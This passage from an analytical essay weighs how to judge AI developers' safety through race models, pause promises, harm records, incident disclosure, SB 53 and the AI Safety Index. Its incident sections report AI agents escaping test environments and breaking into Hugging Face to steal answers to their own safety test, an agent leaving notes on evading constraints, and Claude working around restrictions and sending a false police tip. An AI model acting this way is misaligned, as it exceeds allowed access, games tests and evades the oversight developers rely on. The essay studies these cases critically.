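In the case where everyone's capability is public, a company that enters the race to make it safer can instead make it more dangerous. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.6 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40%. A newcomer then arrives only 0.2 behind the leader. The leader cuts its safety to 0.2 because it fears that the newcomer would overtake it by cutting corners, and the risk doubles to 80%, although the newcomer never wins. If the newcomer could prove that it would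 never cut corners, the leader could stay as careful as before. A careful company that joins the race therefore needs its rivals to believe that it will stay careful.

This simple model has one finish line and one winner, whereas several companies now sell similar AI systems and any of them could cause harm. The teams in the model also can't copy each other's safeguards or lobby for laws, and nobody can measure *µ* or *e* for real companies. The model is useful for showing the direction of a change's effect, but not its size.

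### Promises as moves in a game

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could avoid the worst outcomes by making agreements. A game in which two developers, A and B, can each pause or continue shows which promises might help. The payoffs are invented, and A's is listed first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer gains 1 by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. A promise from A can change what B expects:

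| What A promises, if B believes it | B's payoff if it pauses | B's payoff if it continues | B's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0 | 1 | Continue |
| **"We will pause whatever you do"** | 3 | 4 | Continue |
| **"We will pause if you do"** | 3 | 1 | Pause |
| **"We will pause unless you don't"** (a competitor clause) | 3 | 1 | Pause |

The conditional promise works because B can no longer get the 4 that comes from continuing while A pauses. But it works only if B believes it, and B has reason to doubt it because A would gain by continuing once B has paused. If B thinks A will keep its word with probability *q*, pausing is worth 3*q* to B and continuing is worth 1, so B should pause when *q* is above one third. If being left behind would be a catastrophe, worth −10 instead of 0, *q* has to be above about 85%. Developers that think a lone pause would be disastrous therefore need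 very good ways of checking on each other.

Conditional promises become an excuse to keep racing when every developer makes one and none has to pause first. If two developers each say "we will pause if you do", both keep their word whether they pause together or race indefinitely while each waits for the other. The usual remedy is to set a date and a procedure, such as "we will stop on 1 March if you sign by 1 February and admit inspectors".

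The chance that a developer will have to keep a conditional promise to pause also depends on how many rivals must join. Suppose a developer has four rivals and each would join a pause with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. If the developer promises to pause if all four join, there is a 41% chance that it will have to. If it promises to pause if at least three join, the chance is 82%. With nine rivals, the chance that all of them join is only 13%, so a company that never wanted to pause could promise to do so on that condition with little risk of having to.

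A competitor clause works like a conditional promise, except that both sides start out being careful, so neither has to move first. Its weakness is that each company usually judges for itself whether a rival has stopped being careful. If each of two companies has a 10% chance per year of wrongly deciding that the other has stopped, the chance that both are still careful after five years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

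Whether the unconditional promise is as foolish as it looks in the table depends on why B is racing. Suppose B would rather pause together than win, so that continuing while A pauses is worth only 2 to it. B then continues only because it fears being left behind, and A's unconditional promise removes that fear. The heads of several AI companies have said in effect that this describes them. If they are telling the truth, cooperation is easier than in a prisoner's dilemma, and one company's pause is more likely to lead others to pause than they tend to admit.

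### What rivals copied from Anthropic

The best evidence that Anthropic set a good example is that eleven companies published safety frameworks after it did. But nine of them did so only after the Seoul summit, so the governments that secured pledges there deserve part of the credit, as does METR for proposing the idea of such frameworks.

Developers also copied the form of each other's frameworks more than the substance, since a third of the frameworks have no conditions for halting development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, found in July that several had published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. These sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions. The timing suggests that by then the law was influencing companies more than their competitors'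 example was.

Anthropic's example also influenced the law. California's SB 53, which other states have followed, requires the kind of safety framework that Anthropic published first. This may be the most valuable effect of the early frameworks, because a law also applies to companies that would never have copied Anthropic voluntarily. However, lawmakers who start from the companies' own documents may settle for what the companies already find acceptable.

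The same index contains the main evidence that developers are setting a bad example. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. They said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to be cautious about the grades, but less so about the finding that companies weakened their pledges, since anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

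Google DeepMind and OpenAI loosened their commitments before Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026, so Anthropic's decision can't have caused those changes. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival. These changes may even have influenced Anthropic, since it is easier to abandon a strict promise when rivals have already loosened theirs.

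Anthropic's competitor clause, however, dates from October 2024, four months before Google DeepMind's change and six before OpenAI's. Both companies could have used it as a model for their own exceptions. It is just as likely that all three were responding to the same pressure, and a rival's memo citing Anthropic would be much better evidence of influence than the order of events. Meta published its first framework in February 2025, and the index collected evidence until June 2026, so Meta's retreat may have come before or after Anthropic's rewrite.

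### Offers to pause if everyone else does

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to slow AI development, in a post by Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark. Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal but no brake (Quartz, 2026). According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic thought a pause by a single laboratory would accomplish much less than a collective one. A day earlier, OpenAI had published a report saying that governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

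OpenAI also endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would support one. According to the Future of Life Institute, all these endorsements depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. These omissions can turn a conditional promise into an excuse for not pausing. The companies may still have been sincere, since a company that feared being left behind would ask for the same conditions.

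A more modest request followed in late July, when more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case it becomes necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). The request is sensible because better tools for checking on rivals would raise *q*. The signatories also said competitive pressure was too intense for any laboratory to step back alone. Yet Altman said the Hugging Face hack that month had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. A company can evidently stop for a while without being ruined, at least after a serious accident.

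On 12 September, Amodei argued in his essay that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's position within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump official, then dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would show that they were seeking regulatory capture (rules that protect them from competitors) or staging "an election-season psyop".

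Sacks was too quick to treat inaction as proof of bad faith, because the four could agree on a direction without having terms that anyone could check. But his dare had some force, since each of them had often cited the others as a reason to keep going, and now the others had said they wanted to slow down.

China was the remaining obstacle, and Amodei's position on it is more useful than the June endorsements. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over Chinese ones, since otherwise the Chinese projects would pull ahead. This implies that they can slow down by that much without China's agreement. If the lead were six months, the American developers could in principle spend most of that time on safety. But they would have to agree on how large the lead is, and each would have a reason to underestimate it because of the race.

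On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). This went a step further because it was a statement about his own company rather than about everyone. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI had slowed down only against a baseline, such as the amount of computing power it planned to use for training over the next year.

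### Talks on a standards body

Companies that don't trust each other's promises can ask a third party to verify them. In July, Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* shows that the three companies had begun talks before Amodei's essay, so the essay didn't cause them. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

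Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal oversight of their standards body, but the White House plan stalled. Gold (2026) says in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. By late September the three companies planned to go ahead without the government and launch a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had specified what enforcement powers it would have.

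Whether the body would change companies' incentive to race depends on those powers. Each company will still gain by racing ahead if the body can only publish standards, but the body can remove that gain if it can delay a release or impose a heavy fine. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology makes a similar point in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), where she says that outside testers can't change companies' behavior unless there are also measurement standards, duties to fix what the testers find, and ways to report failures to people outside the company.

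李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the planned safety body, says that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. Any company outside the body would give its members a reason to be less careful. Some people in the industry also fear that the standards could shut out competitors. The French developer Mistral had already complained, in its reply to the safety index, about a handful of companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else. A company can therefore have a respectable reason for opposing the body, and an observer should look at what alternative it proposes before judging its opposition reckless.

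Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers test each other's models before release. Rivals would be strict examiners, but they would also learn exactly how far ahead or behind they were. In the racing model, that knowledge can make everyone less careful. A neutral tester that published only whether a model had passed would avoid most of this problem.

### When one company is to blame

A race involves more than one company, so it is hard to blame any single one for the result. Suppose developer A releases a model early, B responds by cutting its testing from eight weeks to two, and B's model then helps someone cause a disaster. B is to blame for choosing to cut its testing. A may be to blame as well, because B's responsibility does not cancel A's. But A's share should depend on what it could have foreseen and whether it had a reasonable alternative. A is not at fault for B's panic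 if it simply released a well-tested model on schedule.

What a developer can reasonably do depends partly on its position in the race. In the racing model, when capabilities are public, a larger lead lets the leader take more care, so "we have to keep up" is a poor excuse for the company in front. The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks that company was Anthropic in September 2026. His *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race to the bottom makes AI more dangerous, but objects to trusting the company that is winning to set the pace. A leader that slows down alone gives up some of its lead. If it instead asks everyone to slow down together, it may be protecting its position, so the request can be a smaller sacrifice for the leader than for the company in third place.

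Companies that are behind also make choices that affect the race. Closing the gap leaves the leader less room for caution, and refusing every proposed agreement gives the others an excuse to continue. An observer can fairly blame a company for blocking a workable agreement even if no one can trace a disaster to its models.

### Acts an observer can check

Release timing is the most visible evidence of whether a developer is rushing to keep up with rivals, but it is easy to misread. Suppose a developer has four rivals, and each releases a model every 60 days on a schedule unconnected to anyone else's. About 65% of the developer's releases will still come within two weeks after a rival's by chance. Better evidence of rushing is a sign that the developer changed its plans, such as a shorter testing period than for its previous model, or outside testers losing days of access after a rival's announcement.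 Delaying a release to finish tests while a rival gets ahead is strong evidence that a developer is not rushing.

Lobbying for binding rules matters because a law can make every domestic rival stop at once, so nobody has to go first. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators. Amodei called for similar evaluators in September and published principles for legislation in November. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among these principles a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. General support is easy to give, so a company's lobbying on the text of a bill is a better test. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that an updated FRONTIER Act came out in November, along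 with Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories. Outsiders can now see whether each company asks for stricter penalties or for more exemptions.

A company can also turn its conditional promise into a real offer. It would name the rivals that have to join, preferably few enough that they might all agree, and specify what it would stop doing, such as training runs above a certain size. It would let evaluators into its own laboratory before anyone else had signed, which would prove that it can be checked while letting it continue its work. It would also set a deadline for answers and an end date, and let an outside party decide whether anyone had cheated. If rivals accept, the company has to keep its promise. If they refuse, they have to explain why, and the company can claim much more credibly that it is racing only because they are.

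## Harms that have already happened

Judging a developer by harms that have already happened seems to involve much less guesswork than judging it by its counterfactual impact or its effect on the AI race, both of which require guessing what other companies would do. But a list of harms isn't enough to compare developers fairly.

A useful harm record needs an event, such as a crash, a death or a break-in, and a causal link between it and something the developer's system did. It also needs a measure of exposure, which is how much people used the system, in users, hours or miles. Without that measure, a company with a billion users will almost always look more dangerous than one with a million.

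### Waymo's record

Waymo, the driverless taxi company that began as a Google project, has all three. Federal rules require it to report crashes, and it voluntarily publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on the same kinds of streets:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
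|---|---|---|---|
| **Any injury** | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| **Airbag deployed in any vehicle** | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| **Serious injury or death** | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault, so nobody has to settle who caused each one. Human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo had about 180. If the comparison is fair, the difference must come from the way the cars drive.

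The figures for human drivers are partly estimates. About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo had 1.28 of these per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, making Waymo's rate 68% lower. Its rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

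The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways during the years studied, and they often drive empty, which lowers their injury rate but not their overall crash rate. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile and Waymo found 82% fewer, so both studies support the conclusion that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on city streets.

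IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for any other driverless car company, because the others report their crashes but not the miles they drive. Outsiders have the same problem with nearly every company that makes chatbots or agents.

### Deaths and ChatGPT

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT guided him to suicide. OpenAI denies this. In September, Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had found the company responsive to his concerns about children. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over deaths. Florida sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, in June 2026. Fortune's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the state accuses them of ignoring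 safety warnings from inside and outside the company and hiding serious risks from users.

The deaths happened, but the claims about what caused them are allegations. Investigators can read in chat logs what ChatGPT wrote to someone, which is more evidence than they have about most influences on a person's life, but they can't tell from the logs what that person would have done without ChatGPT.

The eight lawsuits are also weak evidence of how dangerous ChatGPT is overall, because they are compatible with it either raising or lowering the suicide rate among its users. In October 2025 it had about 800 million weekly users, and OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of them, or 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations in a given week. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, roughly 70,000 of ChatGPT's users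 would die by suicide in a year even if it had no effect on anyone. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate by just 1%, it would cause or prevent about 700 deaths a year.

A court can decide whether OpenAI is liable for one death by looking at the details of that case. But comparing the danger of ChatGPT with that of Claude or Gemini requires rates of harm for all three, and the companies hold most of the data.

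### Sexualized images made with Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked xAI's model Grok to alter photographs of real people so they appeared undressed or in revealing clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based the estimate on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that time.

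This record is unusually complete because the images were public, xAI's own model made them, and about two-thirds of the sampled images were sexualized. X sued the group in 2023, so the group isn't neutral, but even if its estimate of 3 million sexualized images were ten times too high, the actual number would be 300,000. The users who asked for the images share the blame, though xAI could have made Grok refuse.

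California has been investigating xAI, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, but an investigation does not establish that the company broke the law.

### Agents that left their tests

OpenAI has admitted the main facts of the July 2026 intrusion, in which models it was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face. In a letter to Altman on 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general say the agents were trying to steal the answers to their own safety test (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). In the complaint Bonta filed in November, the California Department of Justice alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

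The event and the causal link are therefore well established, but Bonta has only alleged that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier warnings and misled the public about its safeguards.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the number of tests is unknown. If it ran 10,000 tests, the failure rate is about 0.8%, which would be alarming. If it ran 10 million, the rate is about 0.0008%. The total also doesn't show how serious each case was. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions another model that escaped and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which seems much less serious than breaking into a company.

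On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, including some sites run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one of the company's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, Fortune reported, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

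Anthropic has admitted these actions, but "minimal" is its own assessment of their impact. That assessment seems right for the false tip, though only because nobody acted on it. The company responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### Claude and the school in Minab

The hardest case to classify is a strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reports in 2026 linked it to Claude, which the US military was using. Amodei said that he did not know how Claude was used and that the use broke none of Anthropic's red lines.

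Outsiders can't tell from this whether Claude helped to choose the target, did some unrelated task or had nothing to do with the strike. If it did help to choose the target, an investigator would still have to ask whether officers using older software would have made the same mistake. To calculate an error rate, the investigator would also need to know how many targets Claude had helped to assess, a number the military is unlikely to publish.

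Amodei's two statements are hard to reconcile. If he didn't know how the military had used Claude, it isn't clear how he could be sure that the use crossed no red line. He may have meant that the kind of use described in the reports would not have crossed one. Anthropic's red lines were mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, so a strike that a person had approved would not cross either.

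If Claude did contribute, Anthropic could have followed its principles fully and still had a part in a terrible harm. An observer should record the case as unknown. Recording no harm would reward a company for selling to customers whose work it can't see, and counting the strike's victims against Anthropic would treat a reported link as a proven cause. But Anthropic's decision to sell to such customers is public, so people can judge it now.

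### Moral luck

If OpenAI's agents had broken into a hospital's network instead and a patient had died, nearly everyone would judge OpenAI more harshly, even though its decisions about testing would have been the same. Philosophers call this moral luck, a term Bernard Williams introduced at a symposium with Thomas Nagel in 1976.

In *Moral Luck*, Nagel imagines a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he is guilty only of slight negligence, although he was just as careless. Most people believe that we are to blame only for what we can control, but also that the driver who kills a child is to blame for more than the one who doesn't. Nagel thought these beliefs conflict and that neither is easy to give up.

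Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art in Tahiti. He argued that only success could justify the choice, and that the painter can't know beforehand whether he will succeed. A company that accepts some chance of catastrophe in the hope of curing diseases makes a similar bet. If it succeeds, many people will say the company was right all along. But the people it put at risk did not choose the bet, and they have a complaint even if they survive.

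An observer can judge how much blame a developer deserves separately from what it owes those it harmed. If two drivers neglect their brakes and one hits a child, that driver owes the family something the other doesn't, but a government that wants drivers to check their brakes should fine both. Similarly, OpenAI owes Hugging Face more than it owes companies its agents never reached, but the penalty for careless testing should depend on how much risk OpenAI took.

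### Outcome bias

In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested whether people can judge a decision without being swayed by its result. Their paper, *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, describes five experiments in which students rated other people's decisions about medicine or money. In one case, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. The students rated the decision on a seven-point scale, from 3 for clearly correct to −3 for inexcusable.

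The students rated the decision more favorably on average when the patient lived than when he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. Most of the students the researchers asked agreed that the outcome shouldn't count, but it affected their ratings anyway. About one in twelve patients dies from this operation, so even someone who always decided well would regularly look like a bad doctor.

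The students knew everything relevant that the doctor knew. People judging AI developers usually know less than the developers did, so it is reasonable for them to pay some attention to outcomes. Suppose a careful company has a 5% chance of a serious incident in a year and a careless one has a 20% chance. An observer who can't see inside a company, and at first thinks it equally likely to be either kind, should believe after an incident that there is an 80% chance it is careless. If the observer then learns from the company's internal records how careful it was, the incident should no longer affect that judgment.

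Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", but he wrote that after it happened. What OpenAI knew before July is better evidence of whether the attack was foreseeable. The fifteen attorneys general cite press reports that an agent had earlier left notes on how to get free of OpenAI's constraints, and that monitoring had been disconnected in some earlier tests. If the reports are accurate, running those tests without fixing the problems was a bad decision, and would have been even if the agents had stayed contained.

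### What a clean record can rule out

No AI developer has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that safety frameworks are meant to prevent, but a simple calculation called the rule of three shows that this proves little. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), because a treatment that has harmed none of its first few patients may still be dangerous.

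Suppose a catastrophe has probability *p* in each company-year (one company operating for one year). The chance of *n* company-years without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A common standard is to rule out any *p* that would make this clean record less than 5% likely. The highest remaining *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and for large *n* it is about 3/*n*.

Nine companies operating for three years make 27 company-years. By the rule of three, a clean record over that period is compatible with a catastrophe risk as high as 3/27, or about 11%, per company per year. If each of the nine had that much risk, independently of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next year would be 65%.

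| Yearly risk per company to rule out | Clean company-years needed | Years this would take nine companies |
|---|---|---|
| **11%** | 27 | 3 |
| **1%** | 300 | 33 |
| **0.1%** | 3,000 | 333 |

The risk may be far below 11%, and someone may have other reasons to think it is tiny, but the clean record doesn't show that it is.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which makes the record look more informative than it is. A model from 2023 could not have broken into Hugging Face, so the years when companies had only such models provide little evidence about the danger from the models of 2026. Waymo's record is much stronger evidence because ordinary crashes are common enough to count. It is better evidence about injuries than about deaths, which are rarer.

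### Counting near misses

Near misses happen often enough that observers can learn from them before a catastrophe happens. The yearly risk of catastrophe depends on how many near misses occur and how likely each one is to turn into a catastrophe.

Suppose a company has 80 near misses in a year. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the company's risk for the year was about 7.7%. If the chance was 1 in 100,000, the risk was about 0.08%. Counting near misses means we no longer have to guess how many there were, but we still have to guess how likely each was to become a catastrophe. Counting also shows whether the company is getting safer. If it has 20 near misses the next year, after the same amount of testing, its risk has probably fallen.

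But an observer has to count the right events. Before an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, the company had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe, but slips and falls have different causes from explosions. Similarly, a chatbot's rude answers are probably a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Escapes from test environments, failures of monitoring and thefts of model weights are better guides, because they might be steps in a catastrophe.

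The same event can be both a harm and a near miss. Hugging Face suffered an intrusion and had to investigate it and repair the damage. The intrusion was also a near miss for something much worse, because agents that could break into one company could probably have broken into others.

### The penalty for disclosure

Outsiders can count only the incidents they hear about. A company that looks hard for incidents and publishes what it finds can therefore appear more dangerous than one that does neither. The figures here are invented:

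| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| **Incidents that occurred** | 20 | 100 |
| **Share the company detects** | 90% | 10% |
| **Share of those it discloses** | 100% | 50% |
| **Incidents that outsiders hear about** | 18 | 5 |

B had five times as many incidents, but someone who goes by the public count will think A is more than three times as dangerous. If customers and regulators punish companies by that count, A has a reason to spend less on monitoring, and B can lower its count by monitoring even less than it does now.

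Detection rates probably differ widely. Johnson notes that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on instructions telling the models how to behave.

OpenAI had no legal duty under SB 53 to report the Hugging Face intrusion but disclosed it anyway, and Hugging Face's chief executive praised its cooperation. Within two weeks, fifteen attorneys general were demanding that OpenAI stop such tests. Bonta later used OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control as evidence against it. This response may discourage other companies from disclosing. But Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, according to Constantin, so one company's disclosure may also make it easier for others to follow.

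OpenAI doesn't deserve much credit for finding the intrusion, since the victim found it first. Bonta also faults the company for withholding details of its other incidents. An observer can reduce the penalty on honest companies by asking who discovered an incident, how quickly the company reported it and whether it published enough for others to learn from. An incident that the company found and promptly reported should count less against it than the same incident revealed by a victim or a whistleblower. By this measure, Anthropic gets some credit for disclosing the false police tip, but it would have earned more by reporting it in July.

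Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't impose a penalty. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar limit would make sense for AI, because otherwise a company could escape responsibility for a serious attack just by being the first to report it.

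### Why SB 53 didn't cover the intrusion

Besides making large developers follow their own frameworks, SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. California decided that the Hugging Face intrusion didn't qualify, as Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports. The text of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, lists only four kinds of incident:

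| What the law covers | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|
| **Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury** | No reported death or injury |
| **A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm** | Far below the law's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| **A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury** | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported death or injury |
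| **A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk** | Arguable |

Deception is the only one of these that doesn't require harm to have occurred. But the agents escaped by exploiting a software flaw, and it isn't obvious that this counts as deceiving OpenAI. The law also excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out. OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking, not deception of its own staff, so the exclusion might not have applied. Still, a state official could reasonably decide that the event didn't qualify.

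The result is odd because the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes both. The intrusion fell outside the reporting rule mainly because it did too little damage, so the law left out the kind of near miss that regulators could learn the most from. It also leaves out most harms from chatbots, because deaths tied to separate conversations don't add up to a single incident with more than 50 victims.

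State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that California should have adopted his original, broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI's proposal to amend SB 53 would cover model conduct that "could" breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face intrusion, because this wording doesn't require an injury. The proposal would not cover an attack on the developer itself, which Bonta alleges OpenAI's agents carried out, gaining administrator-level access to critical systems.

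The proposed federal FRONTIER Act goes further. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that three of the Act's four kinds of incident require no harm: unauthorized access to model weights, deception of the developer to get around its controls, and loss of control of a model.

Ziosi and colleagues also think California must ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. But a wider definition of these incidents would help regulators more than outside observers. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law and doesn't require them to include any measure of exposure. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of anonymized, combined information. Outsiders may learn from it how many incidents developers reported, but not which companies had them.

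## How scorecards and watchdogs weigh the standards

Most people who want to judge a developer rely on scorecards, which grade several companies on fixed criteria, and on watchdogs, which follow companies and publicize breaches. They don't have time to compare a developer's policies with its conduct or look up its accidents themselves. Whoever runs a scorecard has to decide what to measure and how much each measure should count. Those choices amount to a position on the four standards, even if nobody involved thinks of them that way.

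### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes one of the broadest scorecards, the AI Safety Index, about twice a year. It produced the summer 2026 edition in four steps:

1. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Most of it came from public documents, but five of the companies also answered a survey of 35 questions.
2. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains.
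3. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade for each domain they were assigned. They could decide for themselves how much each indicator within a domain should count.
4. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains, counting each equally.

An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F nothing. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3.

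| | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| **OpenAI** | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| **Google DeepMind** | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| **Meta** | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| **Z.ai** | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
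| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| **xAI** | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| **DeepSeek** | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| **Mistral** | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute apparently rounds the letters down. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- than to the C+ it received, and xAI failed by 0.05 points. The institute's commentary lists OpenAI's grade as a C+, but the table lists it as a C. The numbers are therefore a better guide than the letters, but the institute publishes them only for the overall grades.

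The experts graded against absolute standards rather than on a curve, so every company could do badly. This fits a view Mowshowitz expresses about Anthropic, that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough. Readers can use the ranking to see which company is most careful and the grades to see whether any of them is careful enough.

Anthropic's overall grade was also a C+ in the previous edition, in December 2025, two months before it dropped its promise to pause. The experts objected strongly to that change and argued that companies should honor such promises whatever their competitors do. They still gave Anthropic the highest grade for its safety framework. They may have thought that its new risk reports and outside reviews made up for the lost promise, or that its policy, though weakened, was still more detailed than anyone else's. The grades alone don't show that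 the experts thought the leading company had betrayed the public's trust.

### What the 37 indicators measure

The table below sorts the indicators by what they measure. The weights assume that the experts counted all the indicators within a domain equally. They didn't have to, so the weights are only a rough guide to what influenced the grades.

| What they measure | Indicators | Number | Implied weight |
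|---|---|---|---|
| **Content of policies and pledges** | Four parts of a safety framework, strategy for existential safety, company structure, quality of the whistleblowing policy, signing the EU code of practice, endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence | 9 | 32.5% |
| **Adherence** | Keeping the Seoul pledge to publish a framework, treatment of whistleblowers, reporting of serious incidents | 3 | 7.5% |
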